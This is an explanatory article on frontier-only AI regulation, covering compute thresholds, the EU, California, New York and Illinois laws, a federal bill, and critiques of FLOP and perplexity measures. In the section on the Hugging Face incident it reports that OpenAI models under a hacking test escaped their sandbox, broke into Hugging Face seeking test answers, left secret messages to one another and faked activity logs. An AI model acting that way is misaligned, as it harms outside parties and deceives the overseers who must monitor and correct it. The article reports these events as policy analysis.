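# Frontier-only AI regulation: compute and capability thresholds and their critics

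## The frontier-only principle and the laws that use it

Frontier-only regulation puts the strictest duties on the developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models and leaves the rest of AI to lighter or existing rules. The European Union wrote a version of this approach into its AI Act in 2024. California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own versions, and a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026 would make the approach national law. Most of these laws count the arithmetic operations used to train a model and apply the strict duties above a fixed number, called a compute threshold. Much of the debate over frontier-only regulation is about where to set this threshold and whether to have one at all.

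"Frontier model" usually means a general-purpose model at or near the most capable level of its time. That meaning shifts with every major release, so a company can't rely on it to tell whether a law applies, and each statute sets its own test. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one trained on broad data, general in its output and adaptable to many tasks) that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The EU AI Act uses a different term, "general-purpose model with systemic risk", for a class that starts at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

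### Counting the operations

These laws measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single arithmetic steps such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the total number of these steps a developer uses to train a model. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, compares this total to the distance a car has travelled. A chip's operations per second would then be the car's speed. Policy writing often confuses the two. Even *Toward a Federal Framework*, a careful comparison of frontier laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, expands "FLOPs" as operations per second.

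California's failed *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), better known as SB 1047, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It defined a computing cluster as machines capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster with that minimum capacity, running at its theoretical maximum, would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations.

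Nobody tallies the steps one by one. For an ordinary language model, engineers use a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words and word fragments of the training text. The factor of six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes roughly two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more.

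Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, is a convenient example because Meta published both figures. The largest version has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The result is nearly four times the EU threshold and a little over a third of the US threshold. Meta would have needed to train a model of the same size on about 41 trillion tokens to cross the US threshold.

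In a "mixture of experts" model, only part of the network processes any given token, so the calculation should include only that part's parameters. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, describes this parameter method alongside a hardware method, which estimates compute from the number of chips, their speed, how long they run and how fully they are used. The study suggests that a regulator could compare the two results to check what a developer declares.

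*The role of compute thresholds* reports no agreed standard for which training to count, and most published estimates cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from bulk data. The laws in California, New York and Illinois also count any later fine-tuning (further training on narrower data), reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material modifications by the developer. The EU total also includes the computation used to generate synthetic training data. A model whose published estimate is just under a threshold may therefore still be over it in law.

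### The proposals of 2023

On May 16, 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed to a US Senate subcommittee that a federal agency license AI efforts above a certain scale of capability. He said a threshold based on the amount of compute would be easiest, but he would prefer a list of things a model could do, even though that would be harder to write. Six days later, Altman and two colleagues, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published a post called "Governance of superintelligence". They wanted an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to inspect and audit efforts above a threshold of capability or of resources such as compute. Below that threshold, they wrote, companies and open-source projects should be free to develop models without licences or audits.

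A longer paper, "Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety", followed in July 2023. Its authors came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, universities and policy institutes. The paper defined frontier AI as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. It called for safety standards, registration and reporting, and some means of enforcement, possibly licensing. An appendix on legal definitions gave 10^26 FLOP as an example of a simple threshold.

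Three months later, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used the same number. CSIS traces most of the American state bills to that order and says EU negotiators, who were working on their own frontier chapter at about the same time, used it as a benchmark. The licensing idea had less influence, and none of the laws enacted since then requires a developer to get a regulator's permission before training or releasing a model.

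### The case for a narrow scope

The case for sparing most of the industry starts from the claim that new dangers appear first in the largest models. More training compute lowers a model's error rate quite predictably, but particular skills arrive less predictably. *The role of compute thresholds* gives the example of GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020. Early versions scored close to zero on simple arithmetic, and performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. If a harmful skill can arrive in the same way, developers of the largest models will encounter it first, perhaps unexpectedly. Some researchers dispute the jumps and attribute them to all-or-nothing scoring, which counts a nearly correct sum as wrong. The usual reply is that such scoring is often appropriate, since a driverless car either crashes or does not. Even if skills improve smoothly, the most capable model will still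 reach any given level of danger first.

Few firms can build such models. Erben and colleagues recommend aiming a compute threshold at the ten to twenty most advanced models. CSIS reports that, as of May 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI was tracking three models above 10^26 FLOP (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. CSIS concludes that the Californian definition would in practice reach only xAI and OpenAI, which developed those three. That conclusion is too strong, because an outside list can include only models whose training compute outsiders can estimate, whereas the statutes apply to the real total, which the developer knows. Erben and colleagues observed in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek was the only maker of the new reasoning models to have shared details of its training methods and compute.

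Compliance costs are another reason for a narrow scope. Writing risk protocols, paying auditors and filing incident reports costs little compared with a training budget of hundreds of millions of dollars, but could be too expensive for a university group or a start-up. California's legislators wrote this reasoning into SB 53, whose findings call for tracking the frontier "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". *The role of compute thresholds* argues that if capabilities reach the leading developers first and spread later, scrutinising those developers may also give society a chance to work out safety practices and defences before others have them.

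The argument for frontier-only regulation depends on the gap between frontier models and the rest. A frontier-only law misses small or specialised models that can do serious harm, and cheap models that soon catch up with expensive ones. Governor Gavin Newsom raised this point when he vetoed SB 1047, and California's legislature conceded it in the findings of SB 53, where it wrote that models from smaller companies may come to pose catastrophic risk "and additional legislation may be needed at that time." The argument does not cover ordinary harms such as biased hiring software, which its supporters leave to other laws. A legislature could also accept the whole argument and still identify frontier models by testing what they can do instead of counting the FLOP used to train them.

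### The laws compared

The table sets out the measures that have used a compute threshold since 2023, apart from the federal bill of 2026.

| Measure | Compute line (FLOP) | Second test | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (US, 2023) | 10^26; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological-sequence data | None | Report training activity, control of the model's weights and safety-test results to the federal government | Revoked January 2025 |
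| EU AI Act (2024) | 10^25, as a presumption that the provider may rebut | None; the Commission may also designate models on other criteria | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, maintain cybersecurity | Duties in application since August 2, 2025 |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | 10^26; 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning a covered model | Compute cost above $100 million; above $10 million for fine-tuning | Safety protocol, ability to shut the model down, yearly outside audit, no release at unreasonable risk of critical harm | Vetoed September 2024 |
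| California SB 53 (2025) | 10^26 | Annual revenue above $500 million, for the heavier duties | All: transparency report with each new model, incident reports within 15 days. Large developers: also a published safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act (2025, amended 2026) | 10^26 | Same as SB 53 | Close to SB 53, with incident reports within 72 hours. Large developers also file a disclosure statement and share the regulator's costs | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
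| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | 10^26 | Same as SB 53 | Close to SB 53, with incident reports within 72 hours. Large developers also need a yearly independent audit | Takes effect January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties start January 1, 2028 |

Executive Order 14110 only required companies above its compute threshold to tell the government what they were training and what their safety tests had found. They could then carry on. The threshold for biological models was a thousandth of the general one, so the drafters were in effect admitting early on that a single number would not suit every kind of danger.

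The EU threshold is the least rigid. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as having "high-impact capabilities" unless its provider can show that, exceptionally, it poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria that include its test results and number of users. Providers of smaller general-purpose models must still produce technical documentation and a copyright policy, duties that CSIS says apply from 10^23 FLOP. Under the EU's 2024 timetable, the duties on providers of general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission's power to fine those providers began a year later. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

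SB 1047 would have covered fewer models than the EU Act but placed much heavier requirements on their developers. A model had to meet both the compute and cost thresholds, with cost calculated at average market prices for cloud computing. As those prices fell, a training run of 10^26 operations would eventually have cost less than $100 million, and the law would have stopped covering the developer even if it had changed nothing. Beyond disclosure, the bill would have required covered developers to take reasonable care against mass-casualty weapons and large cyberattacks, to be able to shut down a model promptly, and to withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

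None of the three enacted state laws contains a comparable ban on release. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), describes a template common to the three, and much of their wording is identical. All three define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

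The revenue test in these statutes determines which duties a developer has, whereas the cost test in SB 1047 helped determine whether a developer was covered. CSIS treats the revenue test as a condition of coverage too, but under the statutes a developer that crosses 10^26 FLOP is covered whatever its revenue. It must publish a transparency report with each new model, giving basic facts such as intended uses and restrictions, must report critical safety incidents, and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A developer whose revenue, counting affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year must also write, publish and follow a safety framework, review it yearly, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of its models. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies its civil penalties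 clause only to these large frontier developers, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

New York adopted this design by amending its RAISE Act. According to CSIS, an earlier version of the act paired a threshold of 10^26 FLOP with one of $100 million in compute cost. It also had a second tier for distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a larger model and so cost far less to train. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley. The amended text uses California's definitions and doesn't mention distillation.

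Illinois made the largest addition to the template by requiring large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Under its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer must publish the auditor's report with permitted redactions. Other legislatures are considering variants. A Massachusetts bill uses California's tests, while a Michigan bill would cover developers based only on their spending: more than $5 million of compute on a model and more than $100 million across all models in the previous twelve months.

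### Federal policy in 2026

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on taking office in January 2025, and for more than a year the federal government had no frontier test of its own. In April 2026 Anthropic released Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, on a restricted basis. CSIS credits that release with pushing the White House toward some form of government review of models before deployment.

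The result was the White House's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model meets that level. The order contains no compute figure. Developers may choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order states that it creates no mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement.

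This is a narrow capability threshold, a line drawn by what a model can do. Under the order, a model with alarming skill in biology but ordinary skill in hacking would not qualify. The threshold also gives developers less notice than a compute threshold does. A company can calculate its planned FLOP total before it starts training, but it has to ask the government where it stands on a classified test. CBS News reported in September, in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), that officials had finalised the order's voluntary framework in August without releasing it. A month later, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI ...*, still listed which models the framework covers as a question without a public answer.

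On June 12, ten days after the order, the government acted against particular models without using a general threshold. It issued an export-control directive that, according to CSIS, blocked non-US citizens from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The models were available again on July 1.

A more conventional proposal is before Congress. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, starts from the states' definition of a frontier model, a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and sorts developers of these models by size. A large frontier developer is one that, with its affiliates, took in more than $50 million over the past 36 months and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a very large frontier developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. The spending test would catch a company that has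 put billions into training but has so far sold too little to meet the states' revenue test. A company with almost no sales would still fall outside the upper tiers, because it must meet both the revenue and spending thresholds.

Duties rise with each tier. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists transparency and incident reports for every frontier developer, and adds a safety framework, registration and a yearly compliance audit for large ones. Very large developers would also have to retain a federally licensed verification organisation, with access to unredacted records, to judge whether their precautions are adequate. The bill would go further than any of the state laws by letting the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use for up to 90 days, renewable on a fresh finding, after finding in writing that the model presented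 an imminent catastrophic risk. This power would apply to every developer above 10^26 FLOP, whatever its revenue.

The bill would also bar states from imposing their own duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. The summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of such laws. State rules on how people and businesses use AI would still apply. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, and it was referred to two House committees that day. In September, the legislative tracker LegiScan's entry for the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further action.

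## Whether training compute identifies dangerous models

A compute threshold can identify dangerous models only if training compute is linked to danger. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler (2024), of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, describe this link in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*. Training compute predicts a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, and lower loss usually goes with greater capability. A more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or if it pursues aims its developer did not intend. Its failures also matter more because more people rely on it.

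The relation between compute and loss is the firmest part of this argument. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), found that loss fell smoothly as compute grew:

loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Using ten times the compute lowered the loss by about 11 percent. No comparable formula relates loss to a model's ability to hack a company or design a pathogen.

Heim and Koessler also give practical reasons for basing thresholds on training compute. A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, and the calculation costs almost nothing. A cloud provider can check the figure without seeing how the model works. Training with that much compute is expensive, so a high threshold mostly applies to companies that can afford to comply.

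Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capability and "an even cruder proxy for risks". They want regulators to use it as an initial filter to decide which developers must notify the government and test their models. The test results should then determine which safeguards a model needs. Heim and Koessler would allow precautions based on compute alone, as long as a developer could drop them if they proved unnecessary. The disclosure duties in SB 53 fit this scheme well. SB 1047 fit it less well because every developer above its thresholds would have needed to be able to shut its model down, whatever the tests showed.

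### The objection from Hooker and Newsom

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and that the thresholds governments had written would probably fail to reduce risk. At the time, Hooker headed Cohere For AI, the research arm of Cohere, which develops and sells language models and so has a commercial interest in how governments regulate them.

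Cohere's policy primer *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), based partly on her essay, compares compute thresholds with those doctors use for low birth weight. Good evidence ties birth weight directly to harm, but the primer finds no such evidence for compute. It points out that small models often outperform much larger ones. Meta's Llama 3 8B, for instance, outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than twenty times as many parameters.

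That comparison overstates the gap between the two models because it counts parameters instead of operations. Llama 3 8B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon 180B on about 3.5 trillion. By the rule of thumb for training compute, the smaller model took roughly 7 × 10^23 FLOP and the larger one 3.8 × 10^24, or about five times as much. The smaller model still performed better, which supports Hooker's point, but a fivefold difference is much weaker evidence against a compute threshold than a twentyfold one.

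Governor Newsom made a similar objection when he vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, he warned that a focus on the largest models "could give the public a false sense of security". He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. According to Legal Dive, he also wanted any California law to rest on "empirical evidence and science". A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same compute threshold.

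### How equal compute can carry unequal risk

Suppose two companies each train a model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, half the Californian threshold, but only one removes duplicates and low-quality text from its training data. That company's model will probably be more capable, because less of its compute was used on text that added little to its abilities. A model trained on thousands of virology papers also poses a different risk from one trained without them.

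The gap can widen after pre-training. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that fine-tuning and similar improvements can raise performance as much as a five- to twenty-fold increase in training compute would. Fine-tuning usually takes about 1 percent of the compute used in pre-training. At those rates, one of the two models could perform like a model trained with 2.5 × 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP, while its official total rose only to 5.05 × 10^25.

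Heim and Koessler concluded that regulators should leave fine-tuning out of the compute count because fine-tuning runs were small. That advice is now outdated. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed about as much compute going into reinforcement learning as into pre-training. The state laws do count this training, but that does not make total compute a reliable measure of capability, since an operation spent on reinforcement learning may add more or less capability than one spent on pre-training.

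Distillation also makes training compute a less reliable guide to capability, because a small model acquires some of a large one's skill without repeating its training. If the large model took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train and the small one took 10^24, counting only the small model's training would include about a two-hundredth of the computation behind it. The EU reduces this gap by also counting the compute used to generate synthetic data.

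Training compute excludes inference compute, which a model uses when it answers or acts. With a million tokens of reasoning, a model may solve a problem that it could not solve with a thousand. If it uses 100 billion parameters for each token, at two operations per parameter, those million tokens require 2 × 10^17 FLOP, or one 500-millionth of the Californian threshold. The user often decides how much inference compute to buy, long after the developer has calculated the training total.

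Specialised models can be dangerous with much less training compute. EvolutionaryScale trained ESM3, a 2024 protein-design model, with about 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Lowering the threshold would not bring such a model under SB 53, because the law covers only general-purpose models. Heim and Koessler leave these dangers partly to other laws.

Finally, the same model can be more or less dangerous depending on who uses it and with what safeguards. A fault in a model can affect far more people if the model has a hundred million users than if it is used only in a laboratory. Heim and Koessler accept this and suggest adding the number of users as a second measure, though nobody knows that number before release.

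A developer might also deliberately keep its reported training compute below a threshold, though Heim and Koessler reply that training with less compute will generally produce a weaker model.

Training compute works well as an initial filter for large models that turn out to be harmless, since their developers only have to do some paperwork and run the tests before being excused from further duties. It works badly for dangerous models below the threshold, because no one has to test them, and missing a dangerous model is a more serious error for a filter than catching a harmless one. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) describes the general trade-off, in which a broad definition burdens benign models and a narrow one misses risky ones.

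### Frontier models below the threshold

On December 4, 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP. Some of them were at the frontier. This is the most damaging evidence so far against California's threshold, because these are general-purpose models from one of the leading developers that frontier laws aim to cover. Hooker and Newsom had worried mainly about small or specialised models.

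SB 53 would still apply to Anthropic, since a single model above the threshold makes a company a frontier developer. But the transparency and incident reports apply only to frontier models, so a Claude model below 10^26 FLOP would need neither.

McCandlish's figure comes from a company that has proposed a lower threshold, 10^25 FLOP, and those models could all have exceeded it. The disclosure is therefore strong evidence against a threshold of 10^26 FLOP but weaker evidence against using compute at all.

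### The Hugging Face incident

While OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in July 2026, the models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Two models, one public and one unreleased, were looking for the answers to the test, according to *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for California legislators from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Hugging Face counted 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13. OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident on July 21.

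No California law required it to. At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. He could have meant either the compute threshold or the law's definition of a reportable incident.

The law's definition of a reportable incident by itself excludes most of what happened. Under the text on CounselStack, a legal research site, a developer must report unauthorised access to a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, if either causes death or bodily injury. It must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law limits to mass casualties or billion-dollar damage. Accounts of the break-in mention no injuries and no losses on that scale.

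The definition also includes one kind of incident that requires no injury: a frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Developers must report such incidents. According to Mission Local, the nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs, which looks very much like deceiving the developer.

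SB 53 does not require developers to report deception that occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it. KQED reads this exemption as covering the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI had designed the evaluation to measure hacking, not deception. Under the law's wording, a better argument for not reporting the incident would have been that the faked logs did not demonstrate a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The incident may have been closer to reportable than Snow's answer implied.

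Compute could still have mattered, because SB 53 encourages but does not require incident reports for foundation models trained with 10^26 operations or fewer, according to the reporting section on CounselStack. If both models were at or below that threshold, OpenAI had no duty to report whatever they did. However, the public explanations from the state and OpenAI concern the type of incident and the stage of development, not the models' compute. The evidence therefore shows that the harm definition was an obstacle to mandatory reporting and that the compute threshold may have been another. Lowering the threshold would not have made the break-in reportable under any of the provisions that require injury or mass damage.

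State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. SB 1047 used the same compute threshold as SB 53 but would have required reports of incidents that raised the risk of critical harm, even if none had yet occurred. SB 53 also began with a wider scope. To answer the bill's opponents, legislators removed models below the compute threshold and limited some types of reportable incident to those that caused actual harm, according to a September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

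OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it. The company wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Developers would have to monitor these models for behaviour that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The proposal would fix the definition of an incident but would not address the question of compute.

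California's Government Operations Agency went further in a report of November 18, 2026. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report recommends mandatory baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. It also recommends expanding incident reporting and letting the state order an emergency shutdown. Under these standards, baseline duties would no longer apply only to frontier developers, although heavier duties still could. These are recommendations, and the scope of the existing law, SB 53, is also unsettled. On November 10, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, listed which companies to cover among the choices California still had to make.

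### Testing capabilities instead

If compute misses dangerous models, a legislature could base the threshold on what a model can do. Evaluators measure this by asking a model expert questions, on virology for example, or by giving it a practical task such as finding a flaw in a simulated computer network. They may also compare how well people complete a task with and without the model's help. The threshold is then a score, or a judgement based on many scores, above which the developer must take precautions.

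OpenAI's safety policy already includes thresholds of this kind. In August 2026 the company announced that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold, meaning it might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security controls. The finding would have been equally alarming however much compute had been used to train the model.

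Capability test results also come late. Evaluators need a trained model, and by the time they have one, the developer has paid for the training and may be using the model internally. The Hugging Face break-in happened during an evaluation of hacking ability, so precautions triggered by the result would have started after the damage. Heim and Koessler reject capability tests as an initial filter for this reason, arguing that a filter must use something a regulator can measure easily and early.

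Evaluation results can also be disputed because they depend on the tools, instructions and number of attempts the evaluators allow. If a model completes a dangerous task in 2 percent of attempts, it will nearly always fail a test that allows one attempt. With a hundred independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 percent. A company and a regulator could both report honest results for this model and disagree about whether it had crossed the threshold.

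*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts whom Newsom convened after his veto, judged compute the most attractive of the thresholds based on a model's cost, but favoured combining it with other measures for most regulatory purposes. The group also considered thresholds based on risk evaluations or on a model's observed effects promising, though practical difficulties remained.

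A law that combines compute and capability thresholds covers fewer models than either test alone would if a model must exceed both, and more if exceeding either is enough. The EU takes the wider approach by letting the Commission designate models below 10^25 FLOP. Under SB 53, compute determines which developers have duties, and large developers define capability thresholds in their own safety frameworks. A capable model below 10^26 FLOP therefore gets no legal scrutiny of its own unless the developer chooses to include it in its framework.

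### Perplexity as a yardstick

A capability measure that was as easy to calculate as a FLOP count, and available as early, would avoid much of this difficulty. On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on a series of limits to how far models may exceed human ability, and that a company show it has adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The Next Web, in "OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get" (2026), reports that they suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea that came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

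Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token in a text. To calculate it, a tester takes the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averages the negative logarithms of those probabilities to get the loss, and raises e to that power:

perplexity = e^loss

If a model typically gives the correct token a probability of one in eight, its loss is about 2.08 and its perplexity is 8, meaning it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Better predictors have lower loss and perplexity.

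Unlike compute, perplexity measures the result of training. Better data or a better design lowers it without more computation, so a perplexity limit could catch some efficient models that a compute threshold misses. Developers can also measure it throughout pre-training, long before they have a finished model to evaluate. Companies would first have to agree on the test text and a common unit, since their models divide words into tokens differently.

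Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier" (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at tasks such as fixing a faulty program without improving its prediction of ordinary text. A company could keep pre-training the same, do more reinforcement learning, and release a more capable model with much the same score.

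Kaplan's objection to OpenAI's proposal also applies to compute thresholds. The case for these thresholds depends on the loss described in the 2020 scaling laws, and perplexity is the exponential of that loss. If loss leaves out much of what makes a model capable, so does a FLOP count that predicts loss.

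## How a fixed number goes out of date

Even a threshold that picks out the right models when a legislature adopts it will soon stop doing so. Developers keep using more compute to train models, so the threshold covers more of them, including some that have fallen well behind the frontier. Developers also get more capability from each operation, so models below the threshold gain abilities that only models above it once had. There is therefore reason to raise the threshold as training runs grow, but also to lower it as efficiency improves.

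### Larger training runs

The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international panel of experts. At that rate, a threshold set at the size of today's largest run would be a tenth the size of the largest run about 17 months later (log 10 / log 5 ≈ 1.4 years).

GPT-4 was the most capable language model when OpenAI released it in March 2023. Epoch AI estimates that it took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, about twice the EU threshold. By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had found 33 models above the threshold, but a company that trained a new model with as much compute as GPT-4 today would still have to notify the Commission.

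### Cheaper capability

Suppose that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. This rate is an assumption, close to an influential early estimate. After t years, the compute needed to match a model that originally took 10^26 FLOP would be:

10^26 / 3^t

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, it drops from 10^26 to 10^25 operations in about 2.1 years. A developer could then reproduce the capability that worried California's legislators with a tenth of the compute, and the model would fall well below the state's threshold.

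The rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites a 2024 estimate of 2.83 times a year, at which the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. The International AI Safety Report, also drawing on a 2024 study, gives two to six times a year. Newer estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found a median of about ten times a year, but individual results ran from 2 to 400 and the paper calls the method "quite unreliable". Anson Ho, who led the 2024 estimate, also gave ten times a year as his best guess in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. The highest of these estimates comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (December 2025), which analyzes how quickly later models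 match a known capability.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Time from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption used above | 3× | 2.1 years |
| 2024 estimate | 2.83× | 2.2 years |
| International AI Safety Report | 2–6× | 1.3–3.3 years |
| A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks | 10× (range 2–400×) | 1 year (5 months to 3.3 years) |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | 10× (80% interval 2–50×) | 1 year (7 months to 3.3 years) |
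| MIRI | 60× | 7 months |

Ho gives several reasons to distrust any exact figure. Many estimates rely on only a few models because developers often keep their training compute secret. Researchers stop using benchmarks once models master them, which makes it difficult to compare models over long periods. Developers can also tune models to score well on benchmarks without making them equally useful for other tasks.

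The gains from better methods may also depend on how much compute a developer has. Gundlach and colleagues compared a modern Transformer with an LSTM, an older design. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient with 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Their experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, a hundred-millionth of the US threshold, so the pattern may not hold for frontier models. If it does, better methods help a university group less than a large company, and the capable models that fall under 10^26 FLOP will come mainly from well-funded developers. The Claude models that Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 are an example.

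Together, the two trends make it hard to say what an up-to-date threshold would be. A law might set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP when the largest run is 10^27. If training runs grow fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, keeping the threshold at a tenth of the largest run would raise it to 2.5 × 10^27 after two years, while keeping it at the same level of capability would lower it to 1.1 × 10^25. The first figure is 225 times the second. A regulator therefore has to decide what the threshold is for before updating it. Erben and colleagues ask whether the EU mainly wants early notice of what the leading developers are building, or oversight of every model at a particular level of capability.

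### Forecasts and counts

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will exceed training compute thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. Kumar and Manning started from Epoch AI's dataset of notable models, built scenarios for how training compute would vary among each year's new releases, and counted the models above each threshold. Their median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 77 models above 10^25 FLOP and 24 above 10^26. By the end of 2028, they expected 103 to 306 models above 10^25 and 45 to 148 above 10^26 (90 percent intervals). They also expected each year to add more models than the year before.

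A month later, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reached a similar result. Epoch AI projected the largest run from spending on hardware, the price of computing power and the length of training. It then used the historical pattern to estimate how many models would come close to that run and how many would use much less. Its median scenario had about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A conservative scenario gave about 10 by 2027, and an aggressive one about 80.

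The published counts above 10^26 are much lower. Of the 33 models on Epoch AI's list, only Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4 have estimates above 10^26, and Epoch AI labels the second estimate speculative. Another eight have no numerical estimate. The list ends around mid-2025, but CSIS still counted only three in May 2026. One of those three, GPT-4.5, appears on the older list at 6.4 × 10^25, so the count can change with these rough estimates even if no one trains a new model.

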